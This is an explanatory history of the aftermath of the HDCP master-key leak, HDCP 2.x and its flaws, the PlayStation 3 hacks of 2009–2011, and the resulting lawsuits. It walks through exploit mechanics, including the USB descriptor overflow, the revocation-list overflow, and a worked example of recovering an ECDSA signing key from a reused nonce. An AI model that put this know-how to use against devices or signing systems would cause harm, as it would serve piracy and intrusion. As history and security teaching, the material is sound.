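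Huang did all this for legal reasons. The DMCA bans a tool if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention (getting round a protection), if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. Huang wanted the master key to have a real commercial use that didn't involve circumvention, so that nobody could equate having or distributing the key with piracy. He argued that there is no circumvention without decryption. He sold the NeTV through Adafruit, an electronics shop.

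Huang's argument isn't conclusive, because the DMCA's definition of circumvention also covers avoiding, bypassing or impairing a protection. But the NeTV doesn't let anyone watch a film they couldn't already watch. The hardware does little to settle whether the NeTV circumvents HDCP, since it uses the same family of FPGA as the Bochum interceptor. One of Huang's readers remarked that anyone clever enough to set up the attack could also record the unencrypted video.

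### How much piracy did the leak cause?

Nobody seems to have measured how much piracy the leak enabled, but it was probably very little, at least for films on disc, because copying the disc was easier than recording the signal on the cable. A Blu-ray disc holds at most 50 gigabytes, while two hours of uncompressed film on an HDMI cable, at 24 frames a second, take up about a terabyte. König's press release acknowledged that the Bochum attack was of little interest to pirates because they had simpler methods, and The Register agreed.

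People could already remove HDCP before the master key was published. Manufacturers of televisions could buy chips that decrypt HDCP, and some of these chips ended up in boxes that passed the decrypted signal on. One of Schneier's readers had a $25 HDMI switch that did this. Another doubted that such cheap ones were on sale, but knew of a more specialised product. But these boxes used genuine device keys, which the licensing body could revoke. With the master key, a manufacturer could give every box a new key.

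HDCP mattered more where there was no easily copied disc. A digital television recorder might send a programme to the screen only through a protected cable. One reader looked forward to making perfect copies of such programmes for friends who didn't subscribe. Another mentioned Super Audio CDs, a high-quality music format with about 7,000 titles, from which nobody had yet extracted the original digital recording. An HDMI cable could carry that recording, so the leak offered a way to extract it.

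### Replacing the arithmetic

Digital Content Protection LLC had published HDCP 2.0 in 2008, two years before the leak. The new version replaced the addition scheme with standard public-key cryptography, but it was at first for wireless and network connections. Version 2.2 brought the new design to HDMI in 2013.

A version 2 television has its own RSA key pair of 1,024 bits, a length that cryptographers already considered short. It also has a certificate, a small file that contains its identifier and public key, which the licensing body signs with a 3,072-bit RSA key. When somebody connects a player, the television sends it the certificate. The player checks the signature and looks for the identifier on the revocation list. It then picks a random 128-bit number, encrypts it with the television's public key, and sends it back. Only the television's private key can decrypt this number. Both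 devices use the number to work out a key for the video, which they encrypt with 128-bit AES.

This is close to what Crosby and colleagues wanted in 2001. Each television's private key is independent of all the others, so someone who extracts forty, or even forty thousand, can't calculate another. Revocation also works again, because an attacker can't create a new identity without the licensing body's signature. A box like the NeTV that only monitors the handshake can't get anything useful from it.

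The root key is now the licensing body's signing key. If it leaked, anyone could make a fake television that players would accept. But it wouldn't let a listener decrypt the video passing between two genuine devices, which the old master table does. All licensed devices still share one secret, a 128-bit constant used to encrypt the video. An attacker who reads it out of one device knows it for all of them, but still needs the key for the particular connection.

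The first versions also had flaws. In August 2012, *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1*, a post on Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering, went through the protocol as an exercise for readers. Green promised at the start that the exercise would turn up bugs.

The worst flaw was in a shortcut called pairing. RSA is slow, so after the first connection the television encrypts the 128-bit number with its own secret and gives the result to the player, which sends it back the next time they connect. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, the television's encryption depended only on that secret and a value the player chose. An attacker who had recorded one such exchange could connect to the same television, reuse the value with a number of their own, and compare the two results to recover the original number. Version 2.2 prevents this by having the television add a fresh random value.

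### What happened to older televisions

In 2010, one of Felten's readers predicted that the industry would release an "HDCP-II", incompatible with everything, and make people buy all their equipment again. Another thought customers would never accept this, and that the new system would arrive with the next generation of devices. The second reader was nearly right. New players could still use the old handshake, so older televisions still showed ordinary high-definition films, but studios required version 2.2 for 4K video, which has four times as many pixels.

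An older television can't do the new handshake, so the player sends it a lower-resolution picture or none at all. This made no difference to most people, because their screens couldn't show 4K anyway, but it did affect those who had bought early 4K televisions without version 2.2. Techdirt's *Warner Brothers, Intel Begin Futile Legal Assault To Defend Ultra HD* (2016) argued that all version 2.2 did was get customers to spend money on new equipment.

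A converter solves the owner's problem by doing the new handshake with the player, decrypting the video, and encrypting it again with the old version for the television. But anyone with the 2010 master key can decrypt the video on the cable to the television, so for a determined pirate, converting to the old version is little different from removing the encryption. Güneysu had warned in 2011 that backward compatibility would preserve the weakness for years. To limit this, the licensing body introduced a marker for films that licensed equipment must not pass on to a device with an older version, but the marker works only if the converter is built to obey it.

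### The lawsuits against sellers

In November 2015, pirated copies of 4K video from Netflix and Amazon began to appear. TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sue 4k Content Protection “Stripper”* noted that 4K streams had been well protected until then, and that nobody knew how the pirates had made the copies. Suspicion fell on HDFury, a range of converters from the Chinese company LegendSky.

Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. sued LegendSky in New York on 31 December. In their *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015), they called the devices "strippers" and warned that studios would be less willing to release 4K films if version 2.2 failed, because the industry had no other widely adopted protection for them. They also quoted LegendSky's admission on its website that a box for removing HDCP was illegal to the letter of the law. On the same website, LegendSky advertised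 the HDFury Integral, a converter that let people watch version 2.2 video on screens that did not support that version.

LegendSky replied that it converted HDCP to an older version rather than removing it, and that both the DMCA and the licensing body's contract allowed this. According to TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims*, it added that Netflix, Disney, NBC and CBS had bought its devices for legitimate purposes, and it countersued for monopolisation. TechRaptor reported that the case ended in a settlement. This left open whether moving a film from a secure protection to a broken one counts as circumvention.

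Another seller, Ace Deal, settled sooner. Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* (2016) reported that Ace Deal agreed to pay $5.2 million, removed the devices from its shop, and accepted a ban on selling similar ones.

Intel's second argument in 2010, that the law still applied, has therefore held up better than its first. The licensing body had more than 550 licensees by the end of 2015, five years after the master key became public. HDCP would lose its hold on the market only if companies with a shop and a bank account sold unlicensed devices, and those companies can be sued effectively. Lawsuits are much less effective against someone who downloads the table and tells no one.

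### Green v. Department of Justice

Huang and Matthew Green went to court in 2016 to challenge the DMCA. Huang wanted to sell a successor to the NeTV, the NeTVCR, which would let people record and edit high-definition video. Unlike the NeTV, it would decrypt HDCP, so his old argument no longer applied. He argued instead that the DMCA violated the First Amendment right to free speech because it prevented people from making lawful use of films, such as putting two side by side for a lesson. Green wanted to publish a book on security research that included code for getting around protections.

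The trial court dismissed their general attack on the law in June 2019, but let them argue that it was unconstitutional in their own cases. The plaintiffs asked for an order protecting them in the meantime. The U.S. Department of Justice objected in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2019) that the NeTVCR would allow piracy on an unprecedented scale, and that once such products were on sale, there would be "no way to reverse the impact" if Huang later lost.

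This is a fair point about any published secret, but by then the master key had been public for nine years and HDCP strippers had been on sale for longer, so the government had little secrecy left to protect. It could still keep an easy-to-use, legal product out of ordinary shops, where it would probably reach many more people than the published key had.

The trial court refused the order in 2021, and the appeals court in Washington agreed on 6 December 2022. In the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, the judges accepted for the purposes of the case that computer code can be speech. But they found that the DMCA regulates what code does, not what it expresses, so the government only had to show that the law served an important interest without restricting speech more than necessary. They relied on testimony that the NeTVCR would "eviscerate" nearly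 every system for protecting video, and noted that Huang had offered no meaningful response. Green did better in practice, because the government's lawyer conceded that he could legally publish his book, even if it included enough code for a reader to piece together a working tool.

The latest ruling came on 2 August 2024, when Pillard (2024), writing for three judges of the same court in *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, rejected the claim that the DMCA is unconstitutional in general. Huang and Green had by then abandoned the claims about their own projects, so no court has given a final decision on the NeTVCR. The 2022 opinion, which found that Huang was unlikely to win, comes closest.

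Pillard described HDCP as the technology that generally protects streams like Netflix's on their way to the screen, and it still does this in 2026. Version 2.3 was released in 2018, and 4K equipment uses version 2.2 or 2.3. New televisions and players usually also support version 1.4 so that they work with older devices. Whenever two devices fall back on version 1.4, they use private keys that anyone can calculate from the table posted in 2010.

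## How the PlayStation 3 signing keys were recovered, 2006 to January 2011

When the HDCP master key appeared on Pastebin in September 2010, only Sony could still sign programs for the PlayStation 3, as far as anyone knew. The console had been on sale for almost four years, and few popular devices had resisted hackers for that long. Michael Steil's blog post *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) lists how long hackers took to run their own software on other devices: 12 months for the Xbox 360, four months for the original Xbox, one month for the Wii, and one day for the iPad.

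The PlayStation 3 was well protected in theory. Its processor has one general-purpose core and several simpler ones, each with its own small memory. Sony ran the loaders on one of the simpler cores so that other software couldn't read or change them. Bushing, Sven and colleagues (2010) explained how this works in *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail*, a talk that the hacker group fail0verflow gave in Berlin on 29 December 2010. The core loads an encrypted program, and the hardware decrypts and checks it. The rest of the console then can't access the core's memory, except for a small area for passing messages.

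The general-purpose core runs three layers of software. The hypervisor controls what memory and hardware the other layers may use. GameOS, the console's operating system, runs on top of the hypervisor, and the game runs on top of GameOS.

### Linux on the PlayStation 3

For about three years, Sony let owners install Linux, a free operating system, through a feature called OtherOS. The Xbox 360 also had a hypervisor, but only the PlayStation 3 let its owner run ordinary Linux under one, as Lawson (2010) pointed out in *How the Playstation 3 Hypervisor Was Hacked*. The hypervisor stopped Linux from using the graphics chip, which ruled out fast 3D games. Some hackers found a way to reach the chip, but Sony blocked it with a firmware update.

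Sony Computer Entertainment America (2012) estimated that fewer than 2,000 owners ever used OtherOS. The company had an interest in a low number because it was asking the US Copyright Office to reject an exemption for people who wanted to run their own software on consoles. The estimate also counts owners rather than machines, and the US Air Force alone collected 1,760 of the older consoles to build a supercomputer. Even if the true number of users was ten times higher, hardly any of the console's tens of millions of buyers used it to run Linux.

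In September 2009 Sony launched a smaller model, the PS3 Slim, without OtherOS, and said that dropping the feature would save money. fail0verflow later got Linux running on a Slim with few changes and took this as proof that Sony's explanation was false. It shows that the hardware could still run Linux, but Sony would have saved something, because it had been employing a technician to answer Linux users' questions.

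A few months later, at the end of 2009, George Hotz announced on his blog that he was trying to hack the console, according to Linux Today's *PlayStation 3 hack*. Hotz was already known for the first hardware jailbreak of the iPhone. (Jailbreaking a device removes the manufacturer's limits on what software it will run.) By 25 January 2010, when MetaFilter's *Cracking the PS3* (2010) appeared, he had claimed that after five weeks of work he could read and write all of the console's memory.

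Hotz attacked the hypervisor from Linux, which he ran through OtherOS. When Linux requests memory, the hypervisor adds an entry to a table that the processor uses to check which memory Linux may use. When Linux releases the memory, the hypervisor deletes the entry. Hotz attached a circuit that disturbed the electrical signals to the memory chips just as the hypervisor was deleting an entry. The deletion failed, but the hypervisor continued as if it had succeeded, so Linux could still write to memory that the hypervisor had marked as free.

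Linux then requested a new table of permissions from the hypervisor. If the hypervisor happened to put this table in the supposedly free memory, Linux could edit it to gain access to the hypervisor's own memory and take control of the hypervisor.

Threatpost's *Inside the PlayStation 3 Exploit* reported that Lawson, a security researcher who had studied Hotz's code, thought the attack was clever and hard to defend against. fail0verflow was less impressed by its practical value. The attack needed awkward hardware and often failed, and the people who used it to copy the hypervisor's code didn't know what to do with the copy. It also didn't affect the loaders, because they ran on the isolated core.

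Sony still reacted strongly. On 28 March, PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) announced that the next update would remove OtherOS from the older consoles too, because of "security concerns". Owners who refused the update couldn't play online or use Sony's online shop, as Linux Pro Magazine's *Playstation 3 Update Locks Out Linux and Ubuntu, Bricks Consoles* (2010) explained. Sony later argued that the weakness lay in Linux, which it could neither control nor patch. This is a reasonable argument for blocking the method Hotz had used, but the update took a feature away from people who had already paid for it, many of whom were hackers.

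### The USB jailbreak

In August 2010 a USB stick called the PSJailbreak went on sale. Steil attributed it to OzMods, an Australian company. fail0verflow said it had no proof of who made the device, but guessed that the maker was in the southern hemisphere.

The stick emulated a USB hub with several devices plugged into it. A USB device identifies itself by sending a description that includes the description's own length. GameOS read the first few bytes to find the length and then requested the whole description. One of the fake devices sent a normal length the first time and zero the second time, so GameOS copied nothing but went on to process the memory where the description should have been. That memory still held data from another fake device, including a false length of about 12,000 bytes.

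GameOS therefore skipped about 12,000 bytes ahead and wrote the next description over its records for a third fake device. Those records included the address of the code to run when that device was unplugged. The overwrite replaced this address with the address of the stick's own code, which the stick had already placed in memory. The stick then simulated unplugging the device, and GameOS ran the code.

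This gave the stick control of GameOS but not of the hypervisor or the isolated core. Control of GameOS was enough for piracy, because people could copy games to the hard drive and alter GameOS to run them from there, and neither the hypervisor nor the loaders prevented this. Sony's hypervisor let GameOS run any code, whereas the Xbox 360's hypervisor requires all code the console runs to have a valid signature. fail0verflow therefore said that Sony had picked a hypervisor meant for sharing a computer between operating systems rather than for security.

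Sony fixed the USB bug with an update, so people looked for a way to reinstall the old firmware. Sony's repair centres did this with a special USB device that put a console into service mode by proving that it held a secret key. The proof used symmetric cryptography, so every console had to contain the key. Hackers who already controlled GameOS read it out and built their own copies of the device. They could then use a service program leaked from Sony to install any version of the firmware.

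fail0verflow used the USB bug for a program called AsbestOS, which replaced GameOS with Linux. It also let the group control a PlayStation 3 from an ordinary computer and send requests to the isolated core. The core would decrypt any Sony program that GameOS gave it, without asking why. Hackers had found a similar weakness in the hard drive, which the console encrypted with the same key throughout. They could copy an encrypted piece of a secret file over part of a film, play the film back, and get the secret piece decrypted.

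### Did closing the console to Linux attract the attackers?

fail0verflow explained the four quiet years by saying that anyone good enough to break the console had no reason to. Steil, who made a guest appearance in the talk, had argued since 2007 that hackers mostly break into devices to run Linux or hobbyists' programs, known as homebrew. Piracy follows because the same locks keep out both. The PlayStation 3 already ran Linux, so hackers left it alone. Counting from when Sony closed it, it lasted 12 months, the same as the Xbox 360. Steil wrote that if Sony had kept OtherOS, the console would have been the first system of its kind that nobody ever hacked.

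Hector Martin (marcan), a member of fail0verflow, supported this in the comments on samzenpus's *Playstation 3 Code Signing Cracked For Good* (2010), a Slashdot post about the talk. He wrote that he had yet to meet anyone who was working on the console before Sony dropped OtherOS and went on to achieve anything worth mentioning.

Hotz doesn't fit this argument neatly. He began after the Slim came out without OtherOS, so the missing feature may have motivated him, and one of Steil's readers said Hotz was looking for holes that would also exist in the Slim. Other readers thought he just wanted to be first. Sony Computer Entertainment America noted that the hackers of early 2010 can't have been trying to restore OtherOS, because the older consoles still had it and the hackers were using it to get in. Although OtherOS may have reduced people's motive to attack the console, it also gave them a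 way to begin.

The PSJailbreak fits even less well. Steil acknowledged that a company had broken a console before the hobbyists did for the first time, and that piracy seemed to be a key motive. One of his readers doubted that anyone could have developed such a product in the four months after Sony removed OtherOS from the older consoles. The 12-month figure is weaker for the same reason. The talk took place 15 months after the Slim's launch, so the 12 months must end with the PSJailbreak in August 2010, and the PSJailbreak wasn't built to bring Linux back.

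Several readers also objected to Steil's choice of examples. His table leaves out the 2006 modification of the Xbox 360's disc drive, whose only purpose was to play copied games. One reader who said he had written a console hack admitted that he did it for piracy and added some anti-piracy measures to protect himself from lawsuits. Another commenter, on Slashdot, argued that people had always wanted to pirate PlayStation 3 games and that Sony's outer defences had simply been good. He said, for example, that the console blocked code from running in memory meant for data, but fail0verflow had found that GameOS did not.

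Steil told the audience that correlation is not causation, and only one console in his table shipped with Linux. His argument is strongest for fail0verflow itself. The abstract for *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and sven, 2010) lists bringing Linux back to the PlayStation 3 among the group's aims, and this group found the mistake in Sony's signatures. Sony therefore probably lost its signing keys sooner because it removed OtherOS. But it's hard to believe that nobody would ever have looked otherwise, since the evidence was in files Sony had distributed to millions of people.

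### What Sony could update and what it could revoke

fail0verflow wanted a console that would start Linux as soon as somebody switched it on, without a USB stick. For this, the group had to break the chain of trust. In the slides for the talk, bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) list the programs in the chain, roughly in the order in which they run:

| Program | What it does | Can Sony update it? | Can Sony revoke it? |
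|---|---|---|---|
| bootldr | Starts lv0 | No | No |
| lv0 | Starts lv1 | Yes | No |
| metldr | Starts the other loaders | No | No |
| lv1ldr | Decrypts lv1 | Yes | No |
| lv1 | Acts as the hypervisor | Yes | No |
| isoldr | Decrypts modules for the isolated core | Yes | No |
| sc_iso and other modules | Run on the isolated core | Yes | Yes |
| lv2ldr | Decrypts lv2 | Yes | No |
| lv2 | Acts as GameOS | Yes | Yes |
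| appldr | Decrypts games | Yes | Yes |
| A game | Runs under GameOS | Yes | Yes |

Revoking a program here means adding it to a list of programs that loaders refuse to run, even though their signatures are valid. Without the list, an owner could reinstall an old program with a known bug, because Sony's signature on it never expires.

Sony couldn't update bootldr or metldr because each console stores its own copies, encrypted with a key unique to that console. It also couldn't revoke the programs near the start of the boot chain because the loaders that ran before them didn't read revocation lists.

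Sony relied on a second check for these early programs. The console read them from its flash memory and ran them, then read them again once the hypervisor was working to make sure they were the current versions. An attacker with some extra hardware could supply old versions for the first reading and current ones for the second. The attacker could swap the revocation list for an older one in the same way, so the "yes" entries in the last column reflect what Sony intended more than what the console could enforce. The Xbox 360 had better protection because some of its updates blow a tiny fuse inside the processor, which permanently prevents the console from going back to an earlier version.

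fail0verflow also used the revocation list to get into the isolated core. A loader copied the list from shared memory into the core's private memory before checking it, so that an attacker could not change the list between the check and its use. But the loader copied as many bytes as the list specified, without checking whether they would fit. The space for the list came just before the loader's own code, so a list that specified a very large length overflowed into the code and replaced it with the attacker's, which the isolated core then ran. Sony had encrypted and signed its lists, but this did not prevent the attack because the loader copied the list before checking it.

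Code running inside the isolated core could read the loader's encryption keys and pass them out. The oversized list could also go in the console's flash memory, where the loader would read it at every start without a USB stick. According to the slides, this already broke the chain of trust on every console sold.

This was only a programming mistake in some of the loaders, and Sony could correct it in later ones. The encryption keys let hackers read Sony's programs but not sign new ones, so they would still need a bug every time they wanted a console to run something. In its slides, the group rated this a fail, but not yet an epic one.

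Sony encrypted each file's signature along with the rest of its header, so outsiders couldn't normally see it. With the loaders' encryption keys, fail0verflow could decrypt the signatures on different files and compare them.

### The random number that stayed the same

Sony signed its files with ECDSA, a standard method based on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Adding together m copies of a public starting point G gives the point mG. A computer can calculate mG quickly even when m is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to recover m from mG. The signing key is a secret number k, and the verification key is the point kG.

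To sign a file, the signer computes its hash, e, and picks a new random number, m. The signature consists of two numbers, R and S:

R = (mG)x

S = (e + kR)/m

The x means that R is the first coordinate of the point mG. The arithmetic is modulo a large public prime number, so dividing by m means finding the number that gives e + kR when multiplied by m. (The letters are fail0verflow's. Most textbooks use k for the random number, which can be confusing.)

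Someone who has a signed file knows e, R and S. They could find m from the equation for R only if they could work backwards from a point on the curve. The equation for S is ordinary arithmetic, but it has two unknowns, m and k. Each additional signature adds another equation for S but also a new m, so an attacker always has one more unknown than equations.

Sony's signing software used the same m again and again. Since R depends only on m, it stayed the same too, so the mistake was obvious to anyone who put two signatures side by side. Their equations for S are:

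S1 = (e1 + kR)/m

S2 = (e2 + kR)/m

Now there are two equations and two unknowns. Subtracting the second equation from the first gets rid of k, which leaves S1 − S2 = (e1 − e2)/m. Rearranging this gives the random number, and putting it back into the equation for S1 gives the signing key:

m = (e1 − e2)/(S1 − S2)

k = (mS1 − e1)/R

For example, suppose the arithmetic is modulo 23, the signing key k is 7, and the signer uses m = 5 for both files, whose hashes are 10 and 4. To keep the example simple, R is set to 3 instead of being computed from the curve.

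For the first file, e1 + kR is 10 + 21 = 31, which is 8 modulo 23. Dividing 8 by 5 gives S1 = 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which is also 8 modulo 23. For the second file, e2 + kR is 4 + 21 = 25, and dividing by 5 gives S2 = 5.

The attacker sees only the hashes, R, and the two values of S. With the first signature alone, m could be 1 and k could be 11, or m could be 2 and k could be 10, and so on through every possible m. The second signature by itself would allow m = 1 with k = 8, or m = 2 with k = 2. Only one pair fits both, and the formulas find it directly:

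m = (10 − 4)/(20 − 5) = 6/15 = 5, because 15 × 5 = 75, which leaves 6

k = (5 × 20 − 10)/3 = 90/3 = 30, which leaves 7

The attacker can now sign any file. If its hash is 12, for instance, they can reuse m = 5 and calculate S = (12 + 21)/5 = 33/5 = 2. Sony would have produced the same signature with that m, so no check could tell the forged signature from a genuine one.

The real numbers are much longer, but Martin said the calculation takes milliseconds. Both this attack and the one on HDCP solve simultaneous equations, but HDCP's designers had chosen a linear method, while Sony misused ECDSA, which was sound. The hacker segher, one of the two who later claimed responsibility for the HDCP leak, explained the algebra in Berlin.

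### How such a mistake could happen

The group fail0verflow had never seen Sony's signing code, and instead showed a slide with a joke from the web comic xkcd. *PlayStation 3 Hacked*, by flyingpenguin, describes the joke as a function that should return a random number but always returns 4, with a comment saying the number was chosen "by fair dice roll". Sony's code used more than one number, and none of them was 4. According to a comment quoted in the discussion that Grieu (2010) started in *Alleged recovery of PS3 ECDSA private key from signatures*, each type of loader seemed to have its own number, m, which stayed the same across versions. It looked as if someone at Sony had thought m was a fixed part of the key.

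That would be a careless misreading, but small mistakes are unusually dangerous in ECDSA. ImperialViolet (2013), the blog of the cryptographer Adam Langley, explains that a computer's bad random numbers may make messages it encrypted with RSA readable, but a single signature made with them in DSA, the older method that ECDSA adapts, can reveal the signing key. Even if the signer never repeats m, an attacker with enough signatures can work out the key from a few leaked bits of each m.

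Nick Mathewson (2013), in *What has gone wrong with RNGs in practice*, asked readers not to sneer at Sony until they had looked at the official standards as a hurried programmer would, because the standards explained the need for randomness badly. But one participant in Grieu's discussion pointed out that an elementary test would have caught the problem, since anyone who makes two signatures in a row and finds the same number in both should know that something is wrong.

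Later software can avoid the danger by calculating m from the signing key and the file's hash. Different files then get different values of m, and an outsider can't predict them, even if the computer has no source of random numbers. Pornin (2013) described this method in *Deterministic DSA and ECDSA*. He had circulated a draft in March 2011, after the PlayStation 3 keys had been recovered.

Sony's mistake was in its signing program, which ran on the company's own computers. Martin stressed that the console's code for checking signatures was perfectly good. Sony could sign correctly with a new key, but it couldn't take back the old signatures.

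### Who found which key

Sony used a separate signing key for each level of the system, and by the time of the talk fail0verflow had calculated several of them, including those for lv2, revocation lists and installable software packages. Someone with these keys could write a replacement for GameOS that lv2ldr would accept as Sony's, or issue an empty revocation list that looked genuine.

The group did not have the key for the hypervisor because it hadn't managed to access lv1ldr. It also couldn't sign games, because calculating a signing key required reading the loader that checked the signatures, and the group hadn't yet read appldr. When an audience member asked about games, the speakers said they weren't interested in them.

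The group had planned a demonstration, but it wasn't ready. Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail* first noted that the group had offered no proof, and later added a video that it called a bit underwhelming. The calculation was better proof, since anyone who could decrypt two of Sony's files could repeat it.

fail0verflow didn't publish its signing keys. Martin later explained that the group was afraid of legal trouble, "but we told people exactly how to calculate them, and they did." Within two days it began releasing software tools. Once Sony had sued, the group said that it had never published any keys, MetaFilter's *Sony Sues PS3 Hackers* (2011) reported. This seems to be true of the signing keys, though one of its slides did display a number as an example of the encryption keys it had obtained, and Sony's lawyers said it had also released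 some keys in scrambled form.

Withholding the keys made little practical difference. *Declaration of Ryan Bricker* (2011), a statement by one of Sony's lawyers, describes a public spreadsheet that he found online on 10 January, twelve days after the talk. It listed keys for several levels of the system and credited five other hackers, so Sony would have faced published keys by then even if Hotz had done nothing.

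Hotz found his own way to read metldr, a program fail0verflow had not broken into, then used the group's calculation to get metldr's signing key. On 2 January 2011 he put the program's keys on his website under the heading "keys open doors". He thanked fail0verflow and said he had used its discoveries, and the group confirmed this division of the work.

The PlayStation 3 runs bootldr before metldr, so metldr's key wasn't the first in the start-up sequence. But metldr starts all the later loaders and Sony can't update it, so its key was the root key for those loaders.

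Mogilefsky (2011), in *Declaration of Bret Mogilefsky*, explained to the court on Sony's behalf that anyone with metldr's encryption key could decrypt the loaders Sony distributed and read the keys inside them. If Sony had repeated m at that level too, they could then calculate the signing key for that level. With metldr's own signing key, they could also replace a loader with their own. A homemade appldr doesn't have to check the signatures on games, so its author doesn't need Sony's game-signing key.

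This is why metldr's key mattered more than those fail0verflow had found. Sony could have answered the loss of the lv2 key by sending out a new lv2ldr that trusted a different one, but it couldn't replace metldr. Martin agreed that the publication weakened the console further, particularly for future firmware and newer games. (How much Sony could still rescue is the subject of "What Sony could and could not repair on the PlayStation 3, 2011 to today".)

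Mogilefsky also said that Hotz and fail0verflow had depended on each other, and that fail0verflow could not have developed its method without information from Hotz's attack of early 2010. The second claim is doubtful, because fail0verflow said that hardly anyone had known what to do with the results of that attack, and its own work started from the USB bug. Mogilefsky's claim that Hotz needed fail0verflow is much better supported, since Hotz said so himself.

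### From a key to a working jailbreak

Most owners couldn't use a published key themselves, so Hotz turned it into software over the following week. Sony distributes firmware as encrypted packages, so he used dePKG Firmware Decrypter to open version 3.55. He then changed the firmware to remove or bypass some of its protections, and encrypted and signed the result with the metldr keys. On 7 January he posted a video of a console running this firmware and a homebrew program. The video had more than 730,000 views by 10 January.

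He released the modified firmware, the 3.55 Firmware Jailbreak, on 8 January. An owner could install it without knowing any cryptography. The next day he released his Signing Tools, which encrypted and signed other people's programs so that they would run on the modified firmware. Mogilefsky described the tools as working together with modified firmware, so they didn't make a program run on every PlayStation 3.

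Hotz told the BBC that he hated that his work enabled piracy. Members of fail0verflow had a low opinion of his releases and expected them "to make piracy easier without accomplishing anything intrinsically useful." On his website, Hotz invited the console makers to get in touch if they wanted their next console to be secure, and SiliconANGLE (2011) quoted him as saying it would be fun to be on the other side. Sony's lawyers treated the invitation as an attempt to use the leak to get a job.

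Pirates adapted the jailbreak almost immediately. By 10 January, instructions for playing copied games with Hotz's firmware were online, and a news article had reported the first pirated game on a PlayStation 3 with no extra hardware. Sony Computer Entertainment America later said it saw an immediate rise in illegal copies and no increase in homebrew. The size of the rise is unclear because Sony published no figures and people had been playing copied games with USB sticks since the previous summer.

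In the same comments from 2012, Sony said that nobody had hacked the console since it removed OtherOS, except on machines with outdated firmware. But Sony removed OtherOS in version 3.21, and Hotz had jailbroken the later version 3.55. On 11 January 2011, two days after Hotz released the Signing Tools, Sony's lawyers asked a federal court in San Francisco to order him to stop.

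## Sony's lawsuit against George Hotz, January to April 2011

Nine days after Hotz published metldr's keys, Sony sued him, two members of fail0verflow (Hector Martin and Sven Peter), and up to 100 people it could not yet name. Two of the unnamed defendants used the names Bushing and segher, which also appear in the later account of the HDCP leak.

On the same day, Sony asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until the court can consider the matter properly. It sought the order only against Hotz because, according to Sony Computer Entertainment America's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Expedited Discovery* (2011), the others had hidden their identities behind aliases and privacy services, whereas Hotz had put the keys on his own website.

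### Two laws, and a console that Hotz owned

The complaint included claims for breach of contract, trespass and contributory copyright infringement, but the emergency request relied on two federal laws, the DMCA and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

The DMCA bans both circumvention and the supply of circumvention tools, which it calls trafficking. A federal appeals court had set out a test for trafficking a month earlier, and Sony Computer Entertainment America went through it step by step. The test covers the tool's purpose, marketing and other commercial uses, and whether the measure it defeats effectively controls access to a copyrighted work.

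Sony counted the metldr keys as circumvention devices, along with Hotz's decryption program, jailbreak and signing tools. Although a key is only a number, the law covers parts of a technology, and Sony argued that some of the programs were of limited use without the keys.

The stronger of Sony's two claims was that Hotz's files got round the console's protection. His dislike of piracy was a weak defence against it. Sony had won an earlier case in the same court against sellers of chips for modifying consoles, in which the judge held that customers' lawful uses don't excuse the supplier. If Hotz's files got round the protection, it made little difference that some people wanted them for homebrew.

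The CFAA, a law against breaking into computers, bans accessing a "protected computer" without authorisation and taking information from it. Sony argued that Hotz had done this to his own PlayStation 3. It said the console was a protected computer because it connects to the internet. The user agreement for the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, forbids getting round the console's security, so Sony argued that anyone who did this was using parts of the machine without permission. Sony said the information Hotz had taken was its keys.

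Sony added several more theories under the same law. It called the keys a kind of password, which would make publishing them password trafficking. It argued that making a console less secure counts as damaging it, even if the console works as well as before. It also argued that Hotz attempted extortion by inviting console makers to contact him, because he wanted a job in return. The extortion theory looks weak, because Hotz had published the keys in the same post and had nothing left to threaten Sony with.

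In *Defendant's Supplemental Brief in Opposition to Plaintiff's Ex Parte Motion*, Hotz's lawyer, Kellar (2011), found Sony's approach inexplicable. Sony was accusing his client of exceeding his access to a computer he had lawfully bought, and even of trespassing on it. Under Sony's theory, he wrote, the company could bring anyone who misused a Sony product before a California court, whether they lived in New Jersey, Germany or China.

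No court ever decided whether Sony's CFAA argument was right, and later rulings have made it harder to make. In 2012 the federal appeals court for the western states held in *United States v. Nosal* that breaking a computer's terms of use does not in itself violate the CFAA, and in 2021 the US Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*. Sony could still have argued that encryption, and not just a contract, had kept Hotz out, but it would have had to explain why the owner of a machine can't authorise himself to access it.

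### Could an order still prevent any harm?

To get an emergency order, Sony had to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not put right. It said its affiliates had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the console, including its security, and that piracy would waste this investment, reduce Sony's sales, and damage its reputation with other companies that made PlayStation 3 games. It argued that suing each person who copied a game was impractical, so the only effective method was to stop the people who supplied the tools. It also argued that an order would cost Hotz nothing, since he was giving his files away.

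Kellar replied in a filing that the harm had already happened because the code was on the internet, and "that cat is not going back in the bag" (International Business Times, *PS3 Hacker Fights Sony Court Order*).

Sony partly supported Hotz in its own motion, stating that once the tools were in consumers' hands, the loss of control was "permanent and irreparable". Both sides therefore accepted that nobody could undo the copying that had already happened, and they disagreed about whether it was still worth stopping Hotz. Sony had a reasonable case that it was. A download link on a famous hacker's website reaches people who would never search for a copy elsewhere, and Hotz could also write a new jailbreak when Sony changed its firmware.

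Kellar also gave the court Sony's own web page about update 3.21, which had removed OtherOS, the console's Linux feature (Kellar, 2011, *Exhibit B to Supplemental Declaration of Stewart Kellar*). According to MetaFilter, fail0verflow said publicly that its only motive was to get OtherOS back. This explanation won sympathy, and it may have been true of fail0verflow. But the DMCA has no exception for restoring a feature the manufacturer has removed, and Hotz had demonstrated his jailbreak with a homebrew program, not Linux.

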